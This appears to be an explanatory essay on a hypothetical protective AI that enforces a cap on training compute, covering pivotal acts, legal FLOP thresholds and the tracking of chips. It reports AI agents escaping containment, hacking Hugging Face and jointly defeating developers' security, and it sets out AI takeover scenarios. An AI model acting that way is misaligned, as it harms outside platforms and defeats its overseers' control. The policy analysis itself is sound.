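# Capping only frontier-scale compute as a narrow way to block dangerous rival AI

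## A protective AI that limits only the largest training runs

A protective AI is a hypothetical advanced AI whose only job is to prevent certain catastrophes its designers have specified. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could build one safely. Even if someone did, and the AI was aligned, meaning that it reliably pursued the goals its designers intended, it would still have to deal with rival AIs. A rival AI is any AI outside the protective AI's control that could defeat it or cause one of the catastrophes it exists to prevent.

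One proposal for stopping people from building rivals to the protective AI is a compute cap, which would ban using more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train a model. The protective AI would enforce the cap and leave all other AI research alone. Because the most capable models take an enormous amount of computation to train, it would have to control only a small number of very large computing projects. Whether this would be enough depends mainly on whether a project below the cap could produce a dangerous rival.

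### The AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, described a guardian with far broader powers. His "AI Nanny" would be roughly as much smarter than people as people are than apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a large force of robots. It would be meant to hold off the Singularity, the point at which AI far smarter than people transforms the world, until humanity had worked out how to make that change go well. The nanny would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admits is somewhat arbitrary. Goertzel's later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also allowed for a nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever.

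Goertzel's case rests on the premises that nobody can halt technological progress, that small groups will be able to do more and more damage with fewer resources, and that people will become less able to monitor what others are developing. He also assumes that a nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could be trusted to bring about a good Singularity. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disagreed. According to the reference entry *Nanny AI*, they argued that building a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems.

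In Goertzel's design, the nanny's goal that matters for the compute cap is to prevent the development of technologies that threaten its ability to carry out its other goals. The design's list of goals sets no limit on this one. Almost any advance in AI could contribute to such a technology, and a nanny with worldwide surveillance could monitor all AI development.

Goertzel also discusses futurist Ray Kurzweil's idea of "fine-grained relinquishment", under which humanity would give up only the dangerous parts of a technology. Kurzweil thought the hardest issue was deciding how fine-grained the relinquishment should be. Goertzel doubted that anyone could enforce such selective limits without an AI Nanny. A compute cap can be seen as combining the two ideas, since an AI would enforce it and people would give up only the largest training runs.

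### Pivotal acts and the one-GPU limit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), approached the problem through the idea of a "pivotal act". The entry *Pivotal act* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, people mostly use it for an action that ends the period of acute danger, when somebody might destroy the world with AI. Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck whose aces are superintelligences, some good and some disastrous. Most cards make no difference because the dealing continues, but a card that prevented any ace from appearing would.

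One of Arbital's examples of a pivotal act is a limited AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising, preferably only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. According to the entry, the central question for any limited AI is which pivotal act would make an AI much safer to build if the AI did only that. Enforcing a compute cap is one candidate answer.

Yudkowsky explained in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* why he thinks some such act is necessary. The document lists reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at cognitive tasks in general. He argues that chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He predicts that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, and that actors with an ever smaller share of the world's computing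 power will gain the ability over time. In his view, building a harmless AI doesn't solve this, because others can still build a harmful one. Yudkowsky concludes that the leader must use its AI to do something powerful enough to stop the others, and that no AI weak enough to be automatically safe could do that.

Yudkowsky came closest to the idea of a compute limit in an online discussion in 2021. When another participant suggested destroying every chip factory on Earth with nuclear weapons, he replied that this would not count as pivotal. A generation later, people would have rebuilt the factories, or algorithms would have improved so much that the old farms of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips most used for AI) could support AGI. His example of something that would count was nanomachines that melt all the GPU farms and prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one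 networked GPU. He wrote that this would suspend AGI development "indefinitely pending an unlock", whereas the strikes would only cause a damaging delay.

A participant asked whether the team behind such an act would need a government's support, since the nearest authority would otherwise arrest the team and seize its AI. Yudkowsky answered that melting all GPUs was unrealistic, and that he had chosen the example for that reason. He believed that every real pivotal act lay outside the range of politically acceptable ideas, so he used an example nobody would carry out to discuss how much power was necessary without advocating a plan. He also ruled it out on technical grounds, because nanomachines operating in the open all over the Earth would be a huge alignment problem, harder than the easiest pivotal act he could see. *AGI Ruin* uses "burn all GPUs" in the same way, as a mild overestimate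 of the power an AI would need.

Other people in the 2021 discussion doubted that a limit on GPUs would hold, even with nanomachines to enforce it. Ordinary processors can do much of the same work. Chip designers could study what the nanomachines detected and disguise their products, and volunteers could spread a computation over many separate computers. Someone replied that anyone with such an AI could take further steps as needed. That is plausible, but it means the rule would have to expand.

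The one-GPU limit is also much stricter than a cap on the largest training runs, because it restricts the size of machines whatever people use them for. Many current models need several GPUs just to run, so the limit would prohibit much ordinary use of AI as well as the development of new models. As with the compute cap, though, the enforcer only has to look for hardware, without reading research papers or judging anyone's intentions.

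### Why rivals matter to an AI with a narrow job

Seth Herd (2024) argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that rival AIs would be dangerous even if every one of them obeyed its owner. He expects the first AGIs to follow instructions. If nobody prevents others from building more, AGIs that can improve themselves will spread to a growing number of owners. Sooner or later, one of these owners may tell an AGI to hide, build self-replicating factories, use them to become more intelligent, and attack once it has a method that will work. The factories could be underground or, if necessary, far from Earth.

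Herd thinks that the first to attack would probably win, because surprise attacks are easier to launch than to stop. He describes a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which everyone would be better off if nobody attacked, but each player has a reason to attack before the others do. Decent owners would tend to hesitate, which would give the most ruthless an advantage. Herd acknowledges that nuclear deterrence is a partial counterexample, but only nine countries have had to restrain themselves.

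A reader of the post raised the good objection that if the first attack wins, a pivotal act cannot be so difficult, since a first attack that prevents all later rivals is itself a pivotal act. Herd agreed that the same capabilities would serve for both, but he worried that people with good intentions might wait until the act had become bloodier, or that somebody worse would perform it first.

Herd himself hopes for a global moratorium. He imagines that the first people to talk with a superhuman AGI about world politics will understand the danger, declare a halt to AGI development and proliferation, and promise to share the benefits widely so that other governments agree. They would use their AGI to enforce the halt with as little force as possible. Unless AI progress is very fast, Herd expects the available methods to be fairly conventional, such as hacking rival projects to sabotage them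 and then monitoring closely for new ones. A moratorium on "AGI development" would still need a rule defining what is prohibited, and a compute cap would supply one that an enforcer can measure.

Herd's scenario also shows why a narrow mandate does not keep a protective AI out of other people's AI projects. Suppose its only job is to prevent engineered pandemics. A rival AI that can design a pathogen falls within that job. So does a rival whose owner has no interest in pathogens but wants to remove the protective AI for some other reason, because once the protective AI is defeated, nothing prevents a pandemic. The protective AI therefore has to pay attention to every AI strong enough to defeat it.

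Goertzel argues that the nanny would notice in time if someone were creating a technology smarter than it, much as an intelligent person would when supervising the projects of a room full of chimpanzees. The comparison holds only while the difference in intelligence remains large, and his design makes that harder to guarantee. The nanny has a strong inhibition against rapidly increasing its own intelligence, so to stay ahead it has to keep everyone else from catching up. Goertzel makes an exception for anyone who gets past the nanny's defenses and builds a competitor of similar power.

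A protective AI that wanted to be certain of blocking dangerous rivals would therefore have reason to police all AI research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what this involves, even when governments do the policing and try to keep the restrictions narrow. Besides limiting training, the proposed agreement would ban research that makes general AI systems more capable. Governments would check compliance by gathering intelligence, interviewing researchers and encouraging whistleblowers. Developers of medium-sized models could use only methods from an approved list. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", and support them only because they see no other way to prevent superintelligence.

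An AI with the surveillance powers Goertzel describes could go much further and read every researcher's code and correspondence. A cap on compute alone is meant to avoid that. An enforcer can look for the thousands of expensive, specialized chips that a very large training run needs. Finding a new algorithm would require watching people, because developing one may take only a few researchers and a computer.

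Governments, rather than an AI, could enforce a cap. Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, wanted them to set limits by international agreement, track every GPU sold and be willing to destroy an illegal data center by airstrike. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* objects more generally to relying on a single person, institution or AI for the whole change.

### Training, chips and compute

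A current AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In a training run, software sets these numbers by repeatedly testing the model, measuring how well it did and adjusting the numbers slightly. Scher and colleagues define training broadly to include any computation that optimizes a model's parameters in this way, including cases where a model learns by playing against itself.

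Training has two main stages:

- **Pretraining** comes first. The model learns general patterns from a very large body of data, such as text.
- **Post-training** is all the training after that. It includes fine-tuning, which adapts the model with further examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software reinforces whatever succeeds.

Inference means running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. It does not change the model's parameters.

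Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. This is the main reason to limit training. An enforcer can concentrate on the few places with enough chips to train a dangerous model, but once the model exists, anyone with a copy and a small cluster could run it.

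The usual measure of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a run, while the speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it can perform per second. The two are related as distance is to speed:

*training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization × time*

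Utilization is the share of a chip's maximum speed that it achieves in practice. It is always below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from one another.

Computing speed is often measured against Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI data centers that can perform 989 trillion (about 10^15) FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. One H100-equivalent is that much computing capacity, whatever chips provide it. A rule that uses this unit can cover newer and faster chips without naming each model.

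Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. At 50% utilization, 16 H100s perform about 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP per second, or about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP a year. At that rate, they would take about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level above which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training. They would take about 400 years to reach a cap of 10^26 FLOP.

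A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization performs about 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so it reaches 10^26 FLOP in about a month. The table gives the same calculation for other cluster sizes, also using 16-bit numbers.

| Number of H100s | Utilization | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 64 years | 6,400 years |
| 16 | 50% | 4 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 50% | 23 days | 6.4 years |
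| 100,000 | 40% | 7 hours | 29 days |

These times depend on the precision of the numbers used in training. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which is why Scher and colleagues say 16 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in two years. A developer could finish sooner by using 8-bit numbers but could not fit a larger run under the limit, because the agreement they propose counts each 8-bit operation in full.

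The cap largely determines which clusters an enforcer has to find. At 50% utilization, a developer would need about 6,400 H100s to exceed 10^26 FLOP within a year, but only 64 to exceed 10^24. Fewer would be enough if the developer took longer. Under Yudkowsky's one-GPU limit, if the GPU were an H100, a single machine would need about 64 years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

The arithmetic doesn't measure what a model trained with a given number of FLOP can do, because that depends on the algorithms and the data, and both change.

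### Three conditions for a narrow cap

A protective AI could rely on a compute cap alone if three conditions held:

1. A dangerous rival needs more training compute than the cap allows.
2. The protective AI can find and stop training runs above the cap.
3. It can leave everything below the cap alone.

Barnett states the first two in similar form, writing that training thresholds work only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters to train and the models people can train below the threshold remain harmless. He also co-wrote the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, and his analysis builds on it, so neither work independently supports the other.

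Nobody knows exactly how much compute a dangerous model requires, so the cap could be too high from the start. It could also become too high later, as better methods reduce the compute needed. Barnett's answer is to lower the cap if that happens.

A lower cap keeps models further from dangerous abilities, but it gives the protective AI less time to stop a large violator. Suppose someone secretly starts a run on 100,000 H100s. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the protective AI has about a month to find the cluster, establish what it is doing and intervene before the run exceeds the cap. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, it has seven hours, so it would have to know about big clusters in advance.

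Unlike the plans it most resembles, the narrow cap restricts only the largest training runs. Barnett's plan also limits research, particularly research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes it easier to split training among separate clusters. He expects governments to need some such limits if they want to restrain AI for more than a few months, and Scher and colleagues agree.

A cap on only the largest training runs leaves researchers free to improve algorithms. Their improvements will reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model, which may eventually fit below the limit. The protective AI could respond by lowering the cap, but each reduction would bring more ordinary research under its control. If it left the cap alone, it would have to tolerate rivals trained within the rules and rely on being strong enough to defeat them.

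## Where the compute limit would be set

The main laws and proposals set compute thresholds between 10^22 and 10^27 FLOP, so the highest is 100,000 times the lowest. Some require only paperwork from a developer who exceeds the threshold, while others would stop the training run.

### Why training compute is the trigger

The danger of a model depends on what it can do, so a limit on abilities would be more direct than a limit on compute. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and by then it may be impossible to contain. They can estimate the compute before they begin, and outsiders can check the figure by monitoring the chips. A developer is also unlikely to cross a compute threshold by accident.

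Compute is a rough guide to ability because of scaling laws, which are regular patterns in how models improve as developers make them larger. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known ones for language models in 2020. They measured a model's loss, a score that gets lower as the model gets better at predicting text. When model size and data grew in the right proportions, loss fell as a power law of training compute:

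*loss ∝ C^(−0.05)*

Ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. The pattern held over a very wide range of sizes, so companies can use small training runs to forecast how well a big one will go.

Forecasting what the big model will be able to do is much harder. A loss figure means little until someone connects it to real-world abilities, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Scaling laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same, when both are improving quickly. The laws support the claim that more compute gives a better model, but regulators cannot use them to predict which abilities 10^25 FLOP will produce in three years.

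For the pretraining of a language model, developers usually estimate compute with a simple formula:

*C = 6ND*

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words that make up the training data. To process one token, the computer uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens thus needs

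*6 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP*

Developers choose the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) when they plan a run, so they know roughly whether it will exceed a threshold. Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For these models, N counts only the active parameters, which can be far fewer than the advertised total.

### Thresholds in existing law

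The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission can change the threshold.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in 2026 with a threshold ten times as high. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Anyone who trains such a model, or begins to, is a frontier developer. According to the National Law Review, the most demanding duties apply only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous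 year.

California's compute threshold is hard to change. An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's attorney general adjust which developers it covered. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators removed that power and excluded models below the threshold. The Department of Technology must now review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. Its first report is due by January 1, 2027.

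California's state government is considering measures beyond compute limits. In November, Governor Newsom announced recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), including baseline standards for all AI companies, emergency authority to shut down dangerous models, and power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. In early December, Wolffe (2026) reported in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that Newsom was planning an executive order to help agencies put new AI rules into effect faster.

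Neither the European nor the Californian threshold prohibits a training run. A company can train as large a model as it likes if it carries out the duties that apply above the threshold.

### Thresholds in proposed bans

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty in their 2023 paper *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*. Its main provision would ban developing AI systems with more compute than an agreed threshold. The treaty would also commit countries to negotiate the creation of an international agency to enforce the ban.

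Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, suggested two caps in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*: 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for inference. The inference cap is about the full speed of 100,000 H100 chips. It would limit how much computation a finished system can do in a given time, which the training cap would not.

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and set two lower limits. Developers would have to declare training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, get approval beforehand and accept monitoring. People could keep using existing models, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, but could not apply more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training to them.

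The table shows how many H100s a developer would need to reach each threshold in 30 days, assuming 16-bit numbers and 50% utilization.

| Threshold | Where it appears | What happens above it | H100s to reach it in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring | 8 |
| 10^23 FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Ban on post-training | 80 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Ban on training | 800 |
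| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Duties to evaluate, reduce risks and report | 8,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | SB 53 | Safety and transparency duties | 80,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | Aguirre | Ban on training | 800,000 |

### The reasoning behind 10^24

The 10^24 FLOP limit is below the compute used to train good models that anyone can already download. Scher and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

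The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff wrote the agreement, does not regard those models as dangerous in the relevant sense. It chose a lower number because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. The institute compares this to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. It also thought the best models might already be close to having some dangerous abilities. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons.

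The institute also favored a low limit because it imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years later, by which time better algorithms would have made a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable.

A higher limit would be easier to enforce, because a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is far more noticeable than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips, but the institute gave little weight to this advantage. It did set the monitoring threshold high enough that hobbyists and ordinary computer users wouldn't cross it by mistake.

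The institute describes the result as a gamble, and it involves two bets. The first is that nobody can train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the algorithms and data that existed before the agreement. The second is that nobody could train one with 10^22 FLOP even using forbidden new methods, which a developer could use unnoticed because runs that small can't be monitored.

The 16 H100s that people could keep unmonitored would, at 50% utilization with 16-bit numbers, pass 10^22 FLOP in about 15 days and 10^23 in about five months. Such a run would be illegal, but the inspectors might not know about it. The institute concedes that a cluster of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably.

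One reader commenting on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. An H100 at full speed performs that many operations in a little over a day. The reader concluded that so low a limit would be very impractical to enforce, and that any plan should avoid depending on it. This is a fair point about every compute cap, because no choice of limit will help if the dangerous level is that low.

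Another reader warned that governments might dismiss a limit of 10^24 as far outside current policy, since the European threshold is 10 times as high and the Californian one 100 times. The reader also suspected that legislators had chosen their numbers for political feasibility rather than safety, and the institute agreed. The legal thresholds are therefore weak evidence of where danger begins.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

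AI companies usually keep the compute behind their models secret, so most public figures are outsiders' estimates. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them considerably less. The models below that figure included "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", he said in a passage quoted by the forum commenter Vladimir Nesov. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes post-training.

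McCandlish said that people outside Anthropic generally overestimate how much compute it uses, according to a summary by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms rather than from compute alone, so the growth of training runs is a poorer guide to progress than many had expected. He thought progress might speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. He added that compute still matters a great deal for AI development, but that regulators should also consider what models can do and how much AI is accelerating research.

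McCandlish concluded that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP by itself could miss some highly capable models. Anthropic had called that number a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. He had no access to their figures, but Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do, so more of its models would come under the law for the first time. He acknowledged that publishing the information put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, but said the issue had become too important to keep it secret.

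The disclosure is more credible because McCandlish was arguing for a rule that would add to his own company's obligations, although any company has an interest in appearing efficient.

Nesov's estimates show how far off an outsider can be. He had guessed that the models in Anthropic's Opus 4 series had about 650 billion active parameters and were trained on 120 tokens per active parameter, or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP by the formula above. After the disclosure he changed his guess to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The revision moved his estimate from well above California's threshold to below it. An enforcer that relied on such estimates could easily put a model on the wrong side of a cap.

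McCandlish's disclosure covered only "most" models, so the largest runs may have used more compute. Nesov thinks Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10^26 FLOP, and he considers 3 × 10^26 possible for the first version of Fable 5. If newer methods have since cut the compute needed to a third, training an equally good model would still take about 10^26 FLOP, and a better one would take more. On this view, a cap can still work if the really dangerous abilities appear only in models that take this much compute to train.

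backslashN was more pessimistic and called the news very bad for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One such proposal, called Plan A, would publish advances in algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the proposal assumed, smaller clusters that nobody is watching become dangerous sooner. Another commenter inferred that secret projects would be easier and that a pause could not last as long.

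Based on the disclosure, a cap of 10^26 FLOP on training runs would have allowed most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable in the world at the time. If a model of that class could become a dangerous rival, a protective AI would have to set the cap lower.

### The Hugging Face incident

As an example of what the 10^26 threshold missed, McCandlish cited an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that OpenAI's AI agents had broken out of containment and hacked Hugging Face. California said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

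It was one of several cases. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to agents that worked to defeat their developers' security protocols, sometimes independently and sometimes together. By November, the state's governor counted dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms.

McCandlish blames the compute threshold for the gap in the law, but a reporting rule can also depend on how serious an incident is, and SB 53 focuses on catastrophes. According to the National Law Review, one test in the law is whether a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A hack could fall well short of that, whatever the size of the model. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would bring more models under the law without necessarily making every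 such hack reportable.

The incident matters to a protective AI because agents that can break out of containment and into another company's systems have some of the skills a rival would need. If McCandlish is right that the model behind them was below the threshold, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would not have stopped its developer from training it.

### High caps and low caps

A high cap is easy to defend as a narrow measure because few organizations can assemble 80,000 H100s for a month, and those that can are well known. But Anthropic's figures show that such a cap still allows very capable models.

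A cap of 10^24 FLOP would block new models of that kind, at least with current methods, but it would affect many more people. A developer could reach it in a month with about 800 H100s, for around a million dollars, which many start-ups and some universities could afford. Much of what they train poses no threat. Machine Intelligence Research Institute staff expect to need exemptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations. The enforcer would then have to check that exempt projects were what they claimed to be, which means judging the purpose of research as well as its size.

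SB 53 deals with part of this problem by putting its heaviest duties on companies with high revenue. That makes sense for a law about paperwork, since small companies can least afford to comply and the richest ones train most of the largest models. Exempting low-revenue companies from a ban would be a bad idea, because a rival AI is just as dangerous if its developer has no revenue.

The best number also depends on what the threshold is for. A reporting threshold that is too low makes some harmless projects fill in forms, while a ban that is too low ends those projects. A ban that is too high may allow a rival that nobody can stop. Anthropic's support for 10^25 as a threshold for regulation is therefore not support for a ban at 10^25, and a regulator could reasonably choose different numbers for the two.

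The right limit also depends on what the cap is meant to prevent. The institute notes that someone worried about job losses might want a cap so low that no new model ever surpassed the existing ones. The institute itself aims only to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous AI, and it sets its cap below the current frontier as a precaution because it doesn't know how far above the frontier the danger starts. A protective AI has the same narrow aim. If it could measure more accurately how much compute a dangerous rival needs, it could set a higher cap than cautious governments would choose, though it would still need evidence about models that nobody had trained yet.

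### What counts toward the limit

A threshold also needs rules for counting compute. Without them, honest developers could report different totals for the same work, and a dishonest developer could choose a definition that keeps its total under the cap.

**Numerical precision.** Chips process shorter numbers faster, so the number format affects how many operations a training run performs in a given time. The online discussion *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a company training a model for three months on about 200,000 H100s at 40% utilization would use 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP with 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, the total would be about half that.

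The speed difference between 8-bit and 16-bit training is growing. According to Nesov, Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Suppose an enforcer knows how many Rubin chips a developer used and for how long, and calculates 5 × 10^25 FLOP by assuming 16-bit training. If the developer used 8-bit numbers at the same utilization, the true total is 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP. An enforcer that cannot tell which format the chips are using should assume the faster one.

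SB 53 counts integer and floating-point operations equally, so a developer can't lower its total by switching from one to the other. Using lower-precision numbers doesn't reduce the count either.

**Reinforcement learning.** The formula C = 6ND covers pretraining, in which the data already exist. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates its own attempts, which takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. Developers may then train on only the best attempts.

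Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates 400 billion tokens of attempts, and its developer trains it on the best tenth. Generating the attempts takes 8 × 10^22 FLOP and the training takes 2.4 × 10^22. The total, 1.04 × 10^23, is slightly above the post-training limit that Scher and colleagues propose. A developer who counted only the training would report less than a quarter of the limit. California's definition explicitly includes compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but a cap would need to specify that generating the attempts also counts, including those the developer discards.

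**Synthetic data.** The same issue arises when one model writes training data for another. A model with a trillion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to write a trillion tokens. Training a new model with 10 billion parameters on that text takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The project is therefore at twice the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP if the compute used to generate the text counts, but at 6% of the limit if only the training counts.

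The introductory text of the EU AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts toward a model's total. It is less clear whether the total should also include the compute used to train the model that generated the data. Including it could put almost any small model over a cap if its developer had used a large model to prepare the data, but leaving it out lets a small project benefit from a large model without counting any of the compute used to train it.

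A developer could get around a 10^26 FLOP limit on single training runs by training a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, stopping, and later continuing with another 6 × 10^25. The finished model would have received 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 therefore counts compute used for later modifications toward the original run's total. Developers already have ordinary reasons to train in stages. Nesov thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic both continue pretraining existing models, and that Fable 5.2 may be Fable 5.0 with more training.

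A cap on total training compute is easy enough to apply when one company does all the training. If a second company downloads a model and continues training it, the cap has to assign it a starting total. Starting from zero would let a series of companies train a model with any amount of compute in legal steps. If the second company inherits the first one's total, even a tiny adjustment to a model near the limit could be illegal. Scher and colleagues avoid this for older models by giving post-training its own allowance, but people could use that allowance repeatedly unless somebody kept a running total for each model and the models derived from it.

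To keep such a total, an enforcer would have to know which model each run started from, as well as how many chips it used and for how long. It would also need records of runs far below the cap, including many harmless ones, because any of them might be one stage in training a larger model.

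## Tracking AI chips and building limits into them

Enforcing a compute cap requires locating enough of the world's advanced AI chips and finding out what their owners are doing with them. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart treat these as separate problems in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). Inspectors could start locating chips immediately, but many of the tools for checking how they are used don't exist yet.

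### From the factory to the data center

A few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. Barnett notes that few companies supply the key inputs, including high-bandwidth memory and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. According to Ansari (2026), whose *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* studies 20 ways to monitor or restrict AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the most advanced production, and its only competitors as of 2023 were Samsung and Intel. Inspectors at these factories could count the chips and record an identifier for each one. They would then know how many chips had been made, but not how they were being used.

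A registry could track each chip from its first sale to its destruction. It depends on owners reporting every transfer, so it loses track of smuggled chips. Customs data can help, because an unusual flow of chips through a third country may reveal a smuggling route.

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which already record chip type, hours used, network connections and power consumption for billing. Ansari considers this information usable today. Regulators could also require cloud companies to verify who their large customers are, as banks do. But each company sees only its own customers, so a developer who divides a project among several companies may look small to all of them. These records also don't cover chips that developers own.

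Once chips reach a data center, the enforcer can require registration. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. A 2023 US executive order, which the next administration revoked in January 2025, was far less demanding. It required reports on computing clusters that had very fast internal networks and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, over 6,000 times the capacity Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

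Owners who want to break the rules won't register, so someone has to look for their clusters, and electricity use is one clue. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 80,000 chips that could reach 10^26 FLOP in a month need about 56 megawatts, before counting cooling and other equipment. About 45,000 American homes use that much on average. The 800 chips that could reach 10^24 FLOP in the same time need only 560 kilowatts, or as much as about 450 homes, and many factories and office buildings use more. Ansari cites BLOOM, a language model trained with about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts.

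Infrared cameras can also detect the heat from an undeclared data center. But heat and electricity use don't show whether the computers are training an AI or forecasting the weather. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onward than search for secret data centers. They add that developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites, none of which looks large. Intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections would still help find missing chips.

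Inspection is the simplest way to check a known site. Inspectors can count the chips, install cameras and return to check that the chips are still there. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside data center employees, question those employees and examine the hardware. It argues that this would make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. That is plausible for known sites, but inspection takes a lot of labor, and a lower cap means more sites to visit.

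### Auditing the compute logs

Counting a site's chips gives the maximum number of operations it could have performed. To show that the site stayed within a cap, its owner has to account for enough of the chips' time that too little remains for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting".

At 50% utilization with 16-bit numbers, 10^24 FLOP takes about 560,000 H100-hours, and 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million. The table shows each amount as a share of a year's chip-hours.

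| H100s at the site | Chip-hours in a year | Share needed for 10^24 FLOP | Share needed for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8 million | 6.4% | More than a year's total |
| 10,000 | 88 million | 0.64% | 64% |
| 100,000 | 876 million | 0.064% | 6.4% |
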